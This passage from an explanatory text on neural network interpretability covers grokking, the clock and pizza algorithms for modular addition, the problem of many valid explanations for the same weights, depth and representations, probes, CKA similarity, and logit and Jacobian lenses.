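At first the network memorised its training pairs without using the five frequencies. It then gradually built the general method, while its loss on new pairs hardly changed. Its performance on new pairs improved suddenly when it lost what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step and so favours the solution with smaller weights.

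These measures did not predict when the improvement would come, and the researchers could define them only after analysing the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, this is typical of progress measures. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version computed by removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest resulting loss. This version requires knowing that the solution consists of waves, but not which frequencies the network will use.

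The role of weight decay also differs between experiments. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but Gromov's grokked with plain gradient descent and no regularisation. The weights in Gromov's networks began to grow when generalisation set in, whereas the sum of squared weights in Nanda and colleagues' network fell sharply. The three phases therefore describe one kind of training run well, but not grokking in general.

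There is further evidence that two solutions compete in networks trained with weight decay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this account correctly predicted two new effects. In ungrokking, a network that could generalise loses that ability, and in semi-grokking, a network generalises late and only partly.

### Clocks and pizzas

An explanation of one network may not hold for another that gives the same answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar transformers on p = 59. One had normal attention, while the other mixed its inputs in fixed proportions. Both learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but they used the circles differently.

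The network with normal attention mostly added angles, as in the formulas above. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. The other network found the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. These lines divide the circle into slices, which is why the method is called the pizza algorithm.

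With p = 5, the midpoints for 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all lie on the line for the answer 2, but at different distances from the centre. The closer a midpoint is to the centre, the weaker the score. In the clock algorithm, the score does not depend on this distance. For the correct answer, the scores are:

| Pair | clock, either frequency | pizza, frequency 1 | pizza, frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
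| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

On a circle with 12 numbers, the midpoint between opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 is the centre, where the pizza algorithm can't distinguish between answers. A pizza network therefore depends on several circles, so that pairs that fail on one can be handled by others. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their network, accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 91% with three circles.

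They could tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the two numbers. They also fitted both formulas to the pizza network's scores, using one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. A formula for the wrong algorithm can fit quite well, so a good fit is weak evidence unless researchers have also tried the alternatives.

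When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, the networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to later work.

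### Many explanations for the same weights

Clock and pizza networks have different weights, so we would expect them to need different explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single set of weights has only one explanation. They trained networks on the exclusive-or task from the earlier sections. Each network had two hidden layers of three units, which made it deep but small enough for an exhaustive search.

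The researchers applied two common strategies. The first was to look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then interpret each unit in it as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". In one network, 85 different circuits solved the task perfectly, and each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

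The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Exclusive-or could be computed as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test whether certain units carry out a step of the algorithm, researchers replace those units' activity with their activity on a different input. They then check whether the output changes as it would if that step of the algorithm had received the other input. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the same network. Both passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching their steps to units.

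As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is, because many of the explanations overlap. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection that hardly matters. But overlap doesn't account for all of the disagreement, because two different algorithms also passed the same test perfectly.

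### Could stricter tests or training history decide?

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's activity, including activity outside the circuit. They add that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control what a network does.

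Harder tasks also provide more evidence. Exclusive-or has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation can easily fit them all. Clock and pizza networks also give the same answers as each other, but modular addition produces enough different scores to reveal which algorithm a network uses. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations per task fell, with no clear further drop after four tasks. But more complex data do not always help. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

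Training history narrows the choice in a different way, by limiting which weights a network is likely to end up with. Morwani and colleagues explain why training favours waves over other solutions, and He and colleagues explain why a hidden unit acquires a certain frequency. These results do not solve the problem raised by Méloux and colleagues, which concerns networks whose weights are already known.

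The record of training can still provide evidence against an explanation of known weights. If the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network had appeared only after it generalised, they could not have caused it to generalise. But researchers could not tell from the growth of these frequencies whether the network was using the clock or the pizza algorithm, because both use them. To tell the two apart, they would also have to measure during training how strongly the scores depend on the distance between the two numbers, and they would know to do so only if they had already thought of both algorithms.

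## What is lost when representations are built across many layers?

A second hidden layer creates weights with no labelled unit at either end. Adding a hidden unit to the chain from "canary" to "can fly" shows how this affects training. The chain now has three weights, which might start at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The output is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the error is 0.9.

### Both ends of a weight keep changing

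The step for the middle weight is proportional to the activity that reaches it, 0.5, times the error carried back through the last weight, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This product is 0.225. After one step of size 0.1, the weights are 0.518, 0.4225 and 0.518. The error falls from 0.9 to 0.887, but the product for the middle weight rises to 0.238. If the two outer weights had stayed the same, the product would have fallen to 0.224.

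The first weight receives a 1 whenever the canary is on. The middle weight receives whatever the first weight passes on, and its error signal depends on the last weight. Someone who logged only the middle weight would see it start to change faster for no apparent reason.

The same happens when each layer has many units. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues gave the equation for any layer l of a linear network with L sets of weights, W(1) to W(L):

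τ dW(l)/dt = (W(L) ··· W(l+1))ᵀ × E × (W(l−1) ··· W(1))ᵀ

E = Σyx − W(L) ··· W(1) Σx

E is the remaining error. The product on its right contains all the earlier weights and determines what reaches layer l from the inputs, while the product on its left contains all the later weights and determines how the error travels back to that layer. With one hidden layer, each equation has only one such factor. The equation for a middle layer has two, and both change at every step.

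The modes of the data still separate if the inputs are whitened and the starting weights are aligned, but every layer's output patterns must now match the next layer's input patterns. If all the weights in a mode's chain are equal, its strength u follows

τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

With L = 2, this is the logistic equation for one hidden layer. For the four living things, the modes reach half their final strength at these times, if the networks with hidden layers start from u = 0.001:

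| Hidden layers | all items | animals against plants | canary against salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69τ | 0.69τ | 0.69τ |
| 1 | 1.49τ | 2.15τ | 3.45τ |
| 2 | 3.55τ | 5.36τ | 9.14τ |

A second hidden layer keeps the order of learning but lengthens the wait, because each small weight's step now contains two other small weights.

Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 98 hidden layers on images of handwritten digits. With the best step size for each depth, the number of training steps needed levelled off as they added layers if the starting weights were aligned, but kept growing if the weights were ordinary random ones. Multiplying many random weight matrices strongly amplifies a few directions and shrinks most others almost to nothing, so most of the error signal is nearly lost before it reaches the early layers. Starting each layer with a random rotation avoids this, because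 rotations preserve lengths in every direction.

In a nonlinear network, the slope of each unit's activation function also multiplies the error, and this slope depends on the example. For a ReLU unit, the slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The tables Σyx and Σx therefore no longer contain all the information about the data needed to compute the gradient.

### From a hundred paths to a hundred million

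In a linear network, the effect of an input on an output is a sum over all the paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights. If every layer has 100 units, there are 100 paths from one input to one output through a single hidden layer. Through four hidden layers, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, although the number of weights grows only from 20,000 to 50,000.

Each weight also lies on more of these paths. With one hidden layer, a weight lies on at most one path between a given input and a given output, while with four hidden layers, a weight between the second and third lies on 10,000.

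Computers can easily total the contributions from many paths, because backpropagation adds them up layer by layer without listing the paths. Explaining an output is harder for people. With one hidden layer of 100 units, they could sort the 100 contributions to "canary can fly" and look at the largest. With four such layers there are 100 million paths, so an effect of 1 spread evenly over them would leave each with a hundred-millionth. Large positive and negative contributions can also cancel, so even the largest may explain little.

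With nonlinear units, the relevant paths depend on the input. A path through ReLU units passes on a signal only when every unit along it is on. If half the units in each of the four layers are on, 50⁴ or 6.25 million paths remain, and a different input opens a different set. Similarly, in the small exclusive-or network from the first section, A could affect the output through the hidden unit only when B was also on.

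### Features made of other features

A unit in the first hidden layer combines labelled inputs, whereas a unit in the second combines whatever the first layer has learned. Suppose the first layer has a unit for "animals against plants" and one for "canary against salmon", with the activities calculated earlier. A ReLU unit in the second hidden layer receives both with a weight of 1:

| | animals against plants | canary against salmon | second-layer unit | the same unit after a sign change |
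|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.37 | 0 |
| Salmon | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Oak | −0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rose | −0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second-layer unit detects canaries. But a different random start could just as easily have given the "canary against salmon" unit the opposite signs. The second-layer unit would then detect salmon with the same two weights, as the last column shows. Its meaning can therefore differ between two networks, or change during training, even when its own weights are the same, whereas a weight from the "canary" input always concerns canaries.

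Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, does not change the function a network computes. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent orderings, and four such layers have about 10⁶³². Unit 37 of one trained network therefore has no special relation to unit 37 of another, and methods for comparing networks have to allow for reordering.

How much other freedom there is depends on the activation function. The table lists changes to a hidden layer that the outgoing weights can compensate for exactly, whatever the input:

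| Change | linear | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | yes | yes | yes |
| Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number | yes | yes | no |
| Reverse the signs of a unit's incoming weights | yes | no | yes |
| Rotate the layer so that units mix | yes | no | no |

If the sum arriving at a ReLU unit doubles from 0.5 to 1, its activity doubles too, so halving its outgoing weights restores the output. For a tanh unit, the activity rises only from 0.46 to 0.76, and no single change to the outgoing weights restores the output for every input.

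A nonlinearity thus rules out the rotations that left single units in a linear hidden layer without a fixed meaning. Each unit in a trained ReLU network has a definite pattern of activity over the inputs, up to scale. That pattern may still be hard to interpret, for example if the layer stores more features than it has units, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

### The same picture from different networks

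Reordering and rescaling leave every feature intact, but networks with different features can also give identical outputs. Suppose two networks both output 2|x|, and each has a first hidden layer with one ReLU unit for positive x and one for negative x. In network A, a single unit in the next layer adds the two activities to get |x| and connects to the output with a weight of 2. In network B, the next layer has separate units for positive and negative x, and each connects to the output with a weight of 2.

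Both networks output 1 at x = −0.5 and at x = 0.5. If A's output weight rises from 2 to 3, the output becomes 1.5 at both points. If one of B's output weights rises to 3, the output changes on only one side. Network A represents the symmetry once and uses it for both sides, while B's output is symmetric only because two separate weights happen to match.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a difference of this kind in networks that draw pictures. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces an image. Each hidden unit's activity across all the pixels also forms an image, so researchers can inspect the whole network visually.

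Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users picked the images they liked from a set of 15, and an algorithm produced the next set by randomly altering the underlying networks, sometimes adding units or connections. The process had no target image, but over many generations users arrived at pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote these evolved networks as ordinary layered networks that perform the same computation. They then gave the same layers random weights and trained them by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce each picture.

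The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units represent the overall shape and features such as the eyes and mouth. The network uses only 24 different activity patterns. In the trained network, the hidden patterns are irregular and patchy, and the left and right sides match only at the output.

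The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved networks, this often changed something recognisable, such as how wide the skull's mouth opened or the angle of the apple's stem. In the trained networks, it mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry.

They call the organisation of the trained networks a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, like the two sides of network B. It is entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other, such as the size of the apple and the shape of its stem. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

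Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was just as orderly as the evolved one but in a rotated form. They redrew its hidden layers along the directions in which their activity varied most, which made the patterns only slightly more regular. Changing weights along random directions instead of one at a time still distorted the trained skull and produced meaningful changes in the evolved one. Networks with only ReLU units were also disorganised.

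Braun and colleagues had already shown that correct outputs do not guarantee an orderly representation, but they constructed their example themselves, whereas here ordinary training produced the disorder.

### Does this apply to other deep networks?

It is much less certain that large networks have the same problem, because each network in the comparison learned a single picture. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on very many skulls might learn their symmetry, and that other architectures or carefully chosen penalties might help.

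Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence about language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from correct answers whether GPT-4 has a single procedure for adding or just better coverage of separate cases. For the same reason, these answers are not evidence of fracture in the newer model.

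The comparison also changed several things at once, since the evolved networks started small, had no fixed target and developed under human selection. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, who used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce specific Picbreeder images. Their networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent.

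A recent replication fits this explanation. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which AI agents choose the images. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the agents evolved a skull that was less fractured than one trained by gradient descent, but its parts were less cleanly separated than those of the human-evolved skull.

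Gradient descent can also produce more orderly networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly looked for pairs of hidden units in the same layer with very similar activity, removed one unit from each pair, and continued training. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units showed much clearer left-right symmetry.

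Such improvements were measured by changing each weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score was the share of weights that passed this test. Networks cut to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored 0, so the smaller size alone did not explain the gain. The score peaked at a certain depth for each picture and dropped quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

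When Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures, the orderly structure disappeared. This suggests that more data may not help, although three pictures are still very few.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent but trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity, and penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. The first network still drew the butterfly, but its hidden patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. The method also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97. Combined with weight decay, it cut the number of training steps the transformer needed to generalise by a factor of about 12. These results are evidence that gradient descent does not have to produce fracture. Two of the paper's four researchers had also worked on the original comparison and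 helped propose the hypothesis.

Networks sometimes learn to represent independent processes separately without a penalty. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five independent processes, combining their outputs into a single symbol at each step. Nothing in the data revealed that there were five processes. Tracking all combinations together would take 242 dimensions of activity, while tracking each process separately would take only 10. The trained transformers used about 10, with each process in its own set of directions, and networks with enough dimensions to track all combinations gave similar results.

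This is good evidence that gradient descent can separate independent parts of a task. However, Shai and colleagues used artificial data with a known structure and examined directions in the network's activity, whereas Kumar and colleagues changed weights. A network could keep its features in separate directions and still compute each one in several places.

### What depth makes possible

Some functions are far cheaper to build with many layers. Two ReLU units are enough to fold the range from 0 to 1 in half:

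2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

A pair of ReLU units can compute a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as its input x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into another pair with the same weights gives two peaks, made of four straight pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so ten hidden layers of two units each give 1,024. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU unit can add only one bend, so the same zigzag takes at least 1,023 hidden units instead of 20. Matus Telgarsky used zigzags in 2016 to prove that shallow networks sometimes need exponentially more units than deep ones.

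The deep network in this example also has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths from input to output. The repeated doubling that makes the network compact also multiplies the paths someone would have to trace.

Few practical tasks resemble a zigzag, but many may combine a few things at a time. Suppose a function of eight inputs combines them in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and then combines the last two. It consists of seven two-input functions. Do and colleagues estimate how the necessary size of a network grows in such cases. For functions of modest smoothness and an error of 0.1, the estimate, leaving out constant factors, is about 7 × 10² = 700 for a deep network that follows this structure and about 10⁸ for a shallow network approximating a general function of eight inputs.

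These estimates concern which networks exist. Gradient descent still has to find the right weights, and it may never do so even when a network has a suitable structure.

### A theory that trains one layer at a time

Nobody has a general, solvable model of how deep nonlinear networks learn. The exact solutions for deep linear networks leave out the nonlinearity. The theory of lazy training includes it, but treats the hidden representations as practically fixed.

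*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simplified account of how representations change from layer to layer. The account assumes that the layers train in turn, beginning with the first, and that all starting weights are small, with those in each layer much smaller than those in the layer before it. It covers only a short period of training for each layer.

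Under these assumptions, the units in a layer hardly affect one another, and the untrained later layers contribute only random factors. Write z for the activities of the previous layer and y for the desired output, shifted so that its average is zero. In one step of size η, a unit's incoming weights w then change by approximately

η(c₀m + c₁Cw)

where c₀ and c₁ are random numbers that differ between units. The list m contains the average of y times each activity in z. The table C contains the average of y times the product of each pair of activities.

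The first term strengthens features that are directly correlated with the desired output. The second amplifies directions in which the squared activity is correlated with that output, positively or negatively. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the size of each one's eigenvalue determines how quickly it grows.

For exclusive-or, let each input be 1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, and let y be 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match. The average of y times either input is zero, so m is zero. The average of y times the product of the two inputs is −1, so C has zeros on its diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors correspond to the sum and the difference of the inputs. The square of the difference is 4 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so a nonlinear unit that receives the difference can solve the task.

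Dandi and colleagues turn this into a procedure with two steps per layer. The first step keeps a chosen number of the strongest directions and discards the rest. The second passes the kept directions through random weights and a nonlinear activation function to produce the next layer's activities. After the last layer, an ordinary regression fits the output. The procedure is called low-degree filtering because each layer uses only single features and products of two features.

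If the first layer computes products of two inputs, a second layer can multiply pairs of those products to represent products of four inputs. This works only if every stage is detectable in the averages. Suppose y is the product of four inputs, each of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A deep network could represent y by multiplying two pairs of inputs and then multiplying the results. But when the data cover all combinations of inputs, every entry in m and C is zero for the first layer, so the procedure has nothing to select. According to the theory, then, a deep network does not necessarily learn a task easily just because the task has a layered structure.

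When the stages do leave a trace, depth can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Dandi and colleagues analysed a task with d normally distributed inputs, whose desired output depends on a hidden quantity built in two quadratic stages, the first with about √d intermediate features. A method with fixed features needs at least on the order of d⁴ examples, whereas low-degree filtering needs somewhat more than d^2.5. For 100 inputs, that is 100 million versus 100,000, again ignoring constant factors. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error dropped at about the predicted amount of data, and the first layer's features began to match the true ones at the same point.

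The theory also predicts how much data each feature requires. In a small sample, some directions seem related to the desired output by chance. A real feature becomes learnable once its correlation with the output stands out from this noise, which shrinks as the sample grows. Dandi and colleagues tested this on the task of distinguishing animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They compared the directions found from smaller samples with those from 60,000 images. Individual directions began to match at close to the predicted sample sizes.

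This test examines the procedure itself, so it does not show that trained networks learn the same features. To check this, the researchers compared the procedure with networks trained by gradient descent on the same photographs. With little data, or early in training, the procedure classified new images at least as well as these networks. In networks with four hidden layers that trained one layer at a time, each layer's main directions moved towards the predicted ones while that layer was training, then stayed roughly the same.

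However, all layers normally train together. Assuming that they train one at a time gives each layer fixed inputs and removes much of the mutual dependence that makes deep networks hard to follow. When Dandi and colleagues trained all four hidden layers at once, the clear sequence of steps disappeared. Their account does not yet include corrections that later layers make to earlier ones, long training runs, or the attention mechanism of transformers.

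## What can be read from the layers of a deep network?

A network's weights are fixed after training, and researchers can record a layer's activity for as many inputs as they like. The record is a list of unlabelled numbers, and every method for interpreting it uses something from outside the layer, such as a set of labels, a second network or the model's own vocabulary. This can make it unclear how much of the result came from the layer itself.

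### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a layer's activity. To train one, researchers run many inputs through the finished network, record the layer's activity h for each, and attach a label such as "animal" or "plant". A linear probe computes a score for each label, Wh + b, so it is a network without a hidden layer whose inputs are the hidden units of a larger network. Gradient descent adjusts only W and b. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

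Probes can combine several units to find a property that no single unit represents clearly. In the rotated hidden layer for the four living things, unit 1 responded mainly to the canary and unit 2 mainly to the salmon, so neither had similar activities for the two animals. A probe that subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 gives 0.94 for both animals and −0.94 for both plants.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained separate linear classifiers, called probes, at many points in networks that classify images. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe at the input got 99% of new images wrong. The error then fell almost steadily from layer to layer, to 76% about halfway through and 31% at the last block. Part of this fall may come from the method, because they kept the probes small by averaging each channel over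 the whole image, which left three numbers for the probe at the input and 2,048 for the one at the end.

A later layer can't contain more information about the image than the layers before it, because it receives everything from them. The improvement therefore means the network rearranges information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Training only requires this of the last layer, so it was not obvious that the earlier ones would improve so steadily.

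A probe can succeed even on a network that has not been trained. In a small network for handwritten digits whose weights were still random, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a deeper layer. Without a comparison with an untrained network, researchers might credit training with structure that any random layer would provide.

Probes can also reveal faults that don't show up in the loss. Alain and Bengio built a network with 128 layers, too many for it to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half.

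According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. In the layer for the four living things, each item has its own direction, so a linear probe can learn any grouping of them. For example, a probe that adds the "canary against salmon" and "oak against rose" coordinates gives 0.71 for the canary and the oak and −0.71 for the salmon and the rose. It separates the two groups perfectly, although no property in the data distinguishes them.

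### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) used meaningless groupings of this kind as a test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, a probe can only memorise each word's tag.

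The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity:

| Probe | parts of speech | control task | selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real task, but it can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its success is weak evidence of what ELMo represents.

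Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Linear part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word itself, which is enough for a probe to guess the word's usual part of speech.

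This points to a weakness in the test. The control task is supposed to measure only the probe, but the random tags are also easier to learn if a layer clearly encodes which word it has received. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the test for this reason, after its own method reached 74.48% on a control task and so looked unselective, contrary to its other results. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one could transmit the labels to someone who already has the layer's activity. By this measure, a probe that has to memorise many separate cases scores badly even if it ends up accurate.

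A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which used artificial tasks, the control probes performed at chance, while most of the real probes were almost perfect.

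Even a highly selective probe does not show that later layers use the property it detects. To test that, researchers have to change the probed layer's activity and see whether and how the output changes.

### Comparing two layers

Labels aren't needed to test whether two layers organise the same inputs in the same way. One can measure how similar the representations of any two inputs are in each layer, then compare these similarities between the layers. This avoids matching units one by one, which isn't possible because their order is arbitrary and the layers may differ in size.

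Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does this with a single number. For the linear version, subtract each unit's average activity over all the inputs. Then multiply the activities for inputs i and j unit by unit and add the products to get their similarity Kᵢⱼ. The second layer's similarities Lᵢⱼ come from the same calculation. The score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs, including each input with itself. The result lies between 0 and 1.

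For the four living things, one can compare the trained hidden layer from the earlier sections with two others. The first alternative has a single unit that is 1 for animals and −1 for plants. The second has one unit per item, like the input layer:

| | number of entries | trained layer | animal or plant only | one unit per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item with itself | 4 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Two animals or two plants | 4 | −0.07 | 1 | −0.25 |
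| Animal with plant | 8 | −0.43 | −1 | −0.25 |
| CKA with the trained layer | | 1 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The layer with one unit per item scores 0.96 even though it contains no hierarchy. The other alternative doesn't distinguish a canary from a salmon, but it still scores 0.77. A high score can therefore hide differences that matter a great deal for the task, because the largest similarities dominate the sums.

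The CKA score also stays the same when the activity is rotated or uniformly rescaled, or when the units are reordered. That suits linear networks, but in a ReLU network a rotation can mix units that each had a clear meaning, and the score won't show it.

Another measure uses only nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers list the k closest inputs in each layer and calculate the share that the two lists have in common. With k = 1, the animal-or-plant layer agrees perfectly with the trained layer because each item has the same nearest neighbour in both, such as the salmon for the canary. The measure does not include how far apart the neighbours are, although the canary and the salmon are 1.41 apart in one layer and at the same point in the other.

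### Do large networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even between image and text networks, and approach a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, findings about one large network's representations might apply to others.

To compare an image network with a language model, researchers feed pictures to the first and their captions to the second, then measure how similarly the two arrange the same items. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models matched image networks better.

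Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two features of large networks raise such similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated. One is width. If two layers each have d independent, normally distributed units and there are n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d) by chance. With eight units per input, the highest ratio in their comparison, that is 0.89. Correlations between units in real layers reduce this effect but don't remove it. For nearest-neighbour scores, the chance level with k neighbours is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

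The other feature is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs, so there are more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times to find a threshold c that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed. They then replaced each score T with (T − c)/(1 − c), or with zero if T was below c.

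They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with image networks from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

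*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA covers all the inputs and depends on how similar they are. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores exact distances. For each layer, it finds the shortest set of links that joins every input into a single tree, then counts how many links the two layers share. After the same correction, this measure still rose with capability. When the distances also had to match, the agreement weakened for both neighbours and trees.

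The remaining agreement thus seems to concern which inputs belong together rather than how far apart they are. This does not establish why the networks agree, since they may have learned from similar data with similar objectives. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to inferring a single underlying reality from such measurements. The measurements are also of limited use for reading a layer, because two networks can arrange their inputs identically without either arrangement revealing what the features are.

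### Reading a layer as words

In a language model, the last layer's activity leads directly to a score for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These tokens serve as labels for that layer, and a lens applies them to earlier layers.

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds its results to these numbers instead of replacing them, so the list stays the same length. After the last layer, the model normalises the list and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for each possible next token. These final steps can also be applied to the residual stream of an earlier layer, because it has the same length. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this to show which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.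 It requires no training.

However, the logit lens assumes that every layer encodes a word in the same direction. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the first gives the final score for "fly" and the second the final score for "swim". If an early layer encodes "fly" as (0, 1) and later layers swap the two numbers, the logit lens gives "swim" at the early layer, although the model outputs "fly". Such changes can build up over the many layers between an early layer and the output, so readings from early layers are often meaningless.

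*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced Anthropic's Jacobian lens in July 2026. The lens translates the early activity into the final layer's directions before reading it. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each number in one list changes with each number in another. In the example, the Jacobian describes the swap, so applying it turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which the lens reads as "fly".

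In a real model, these rates vary with the text. The lens therefore uses an average:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

where h(t) is the residual stream at position t of the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such positions in 1,000 texts. The lens multiplies an activity by J and then applies the model's usual final steps. Averaging filters out effects that occur only in one context, so the top words are those that this activity generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

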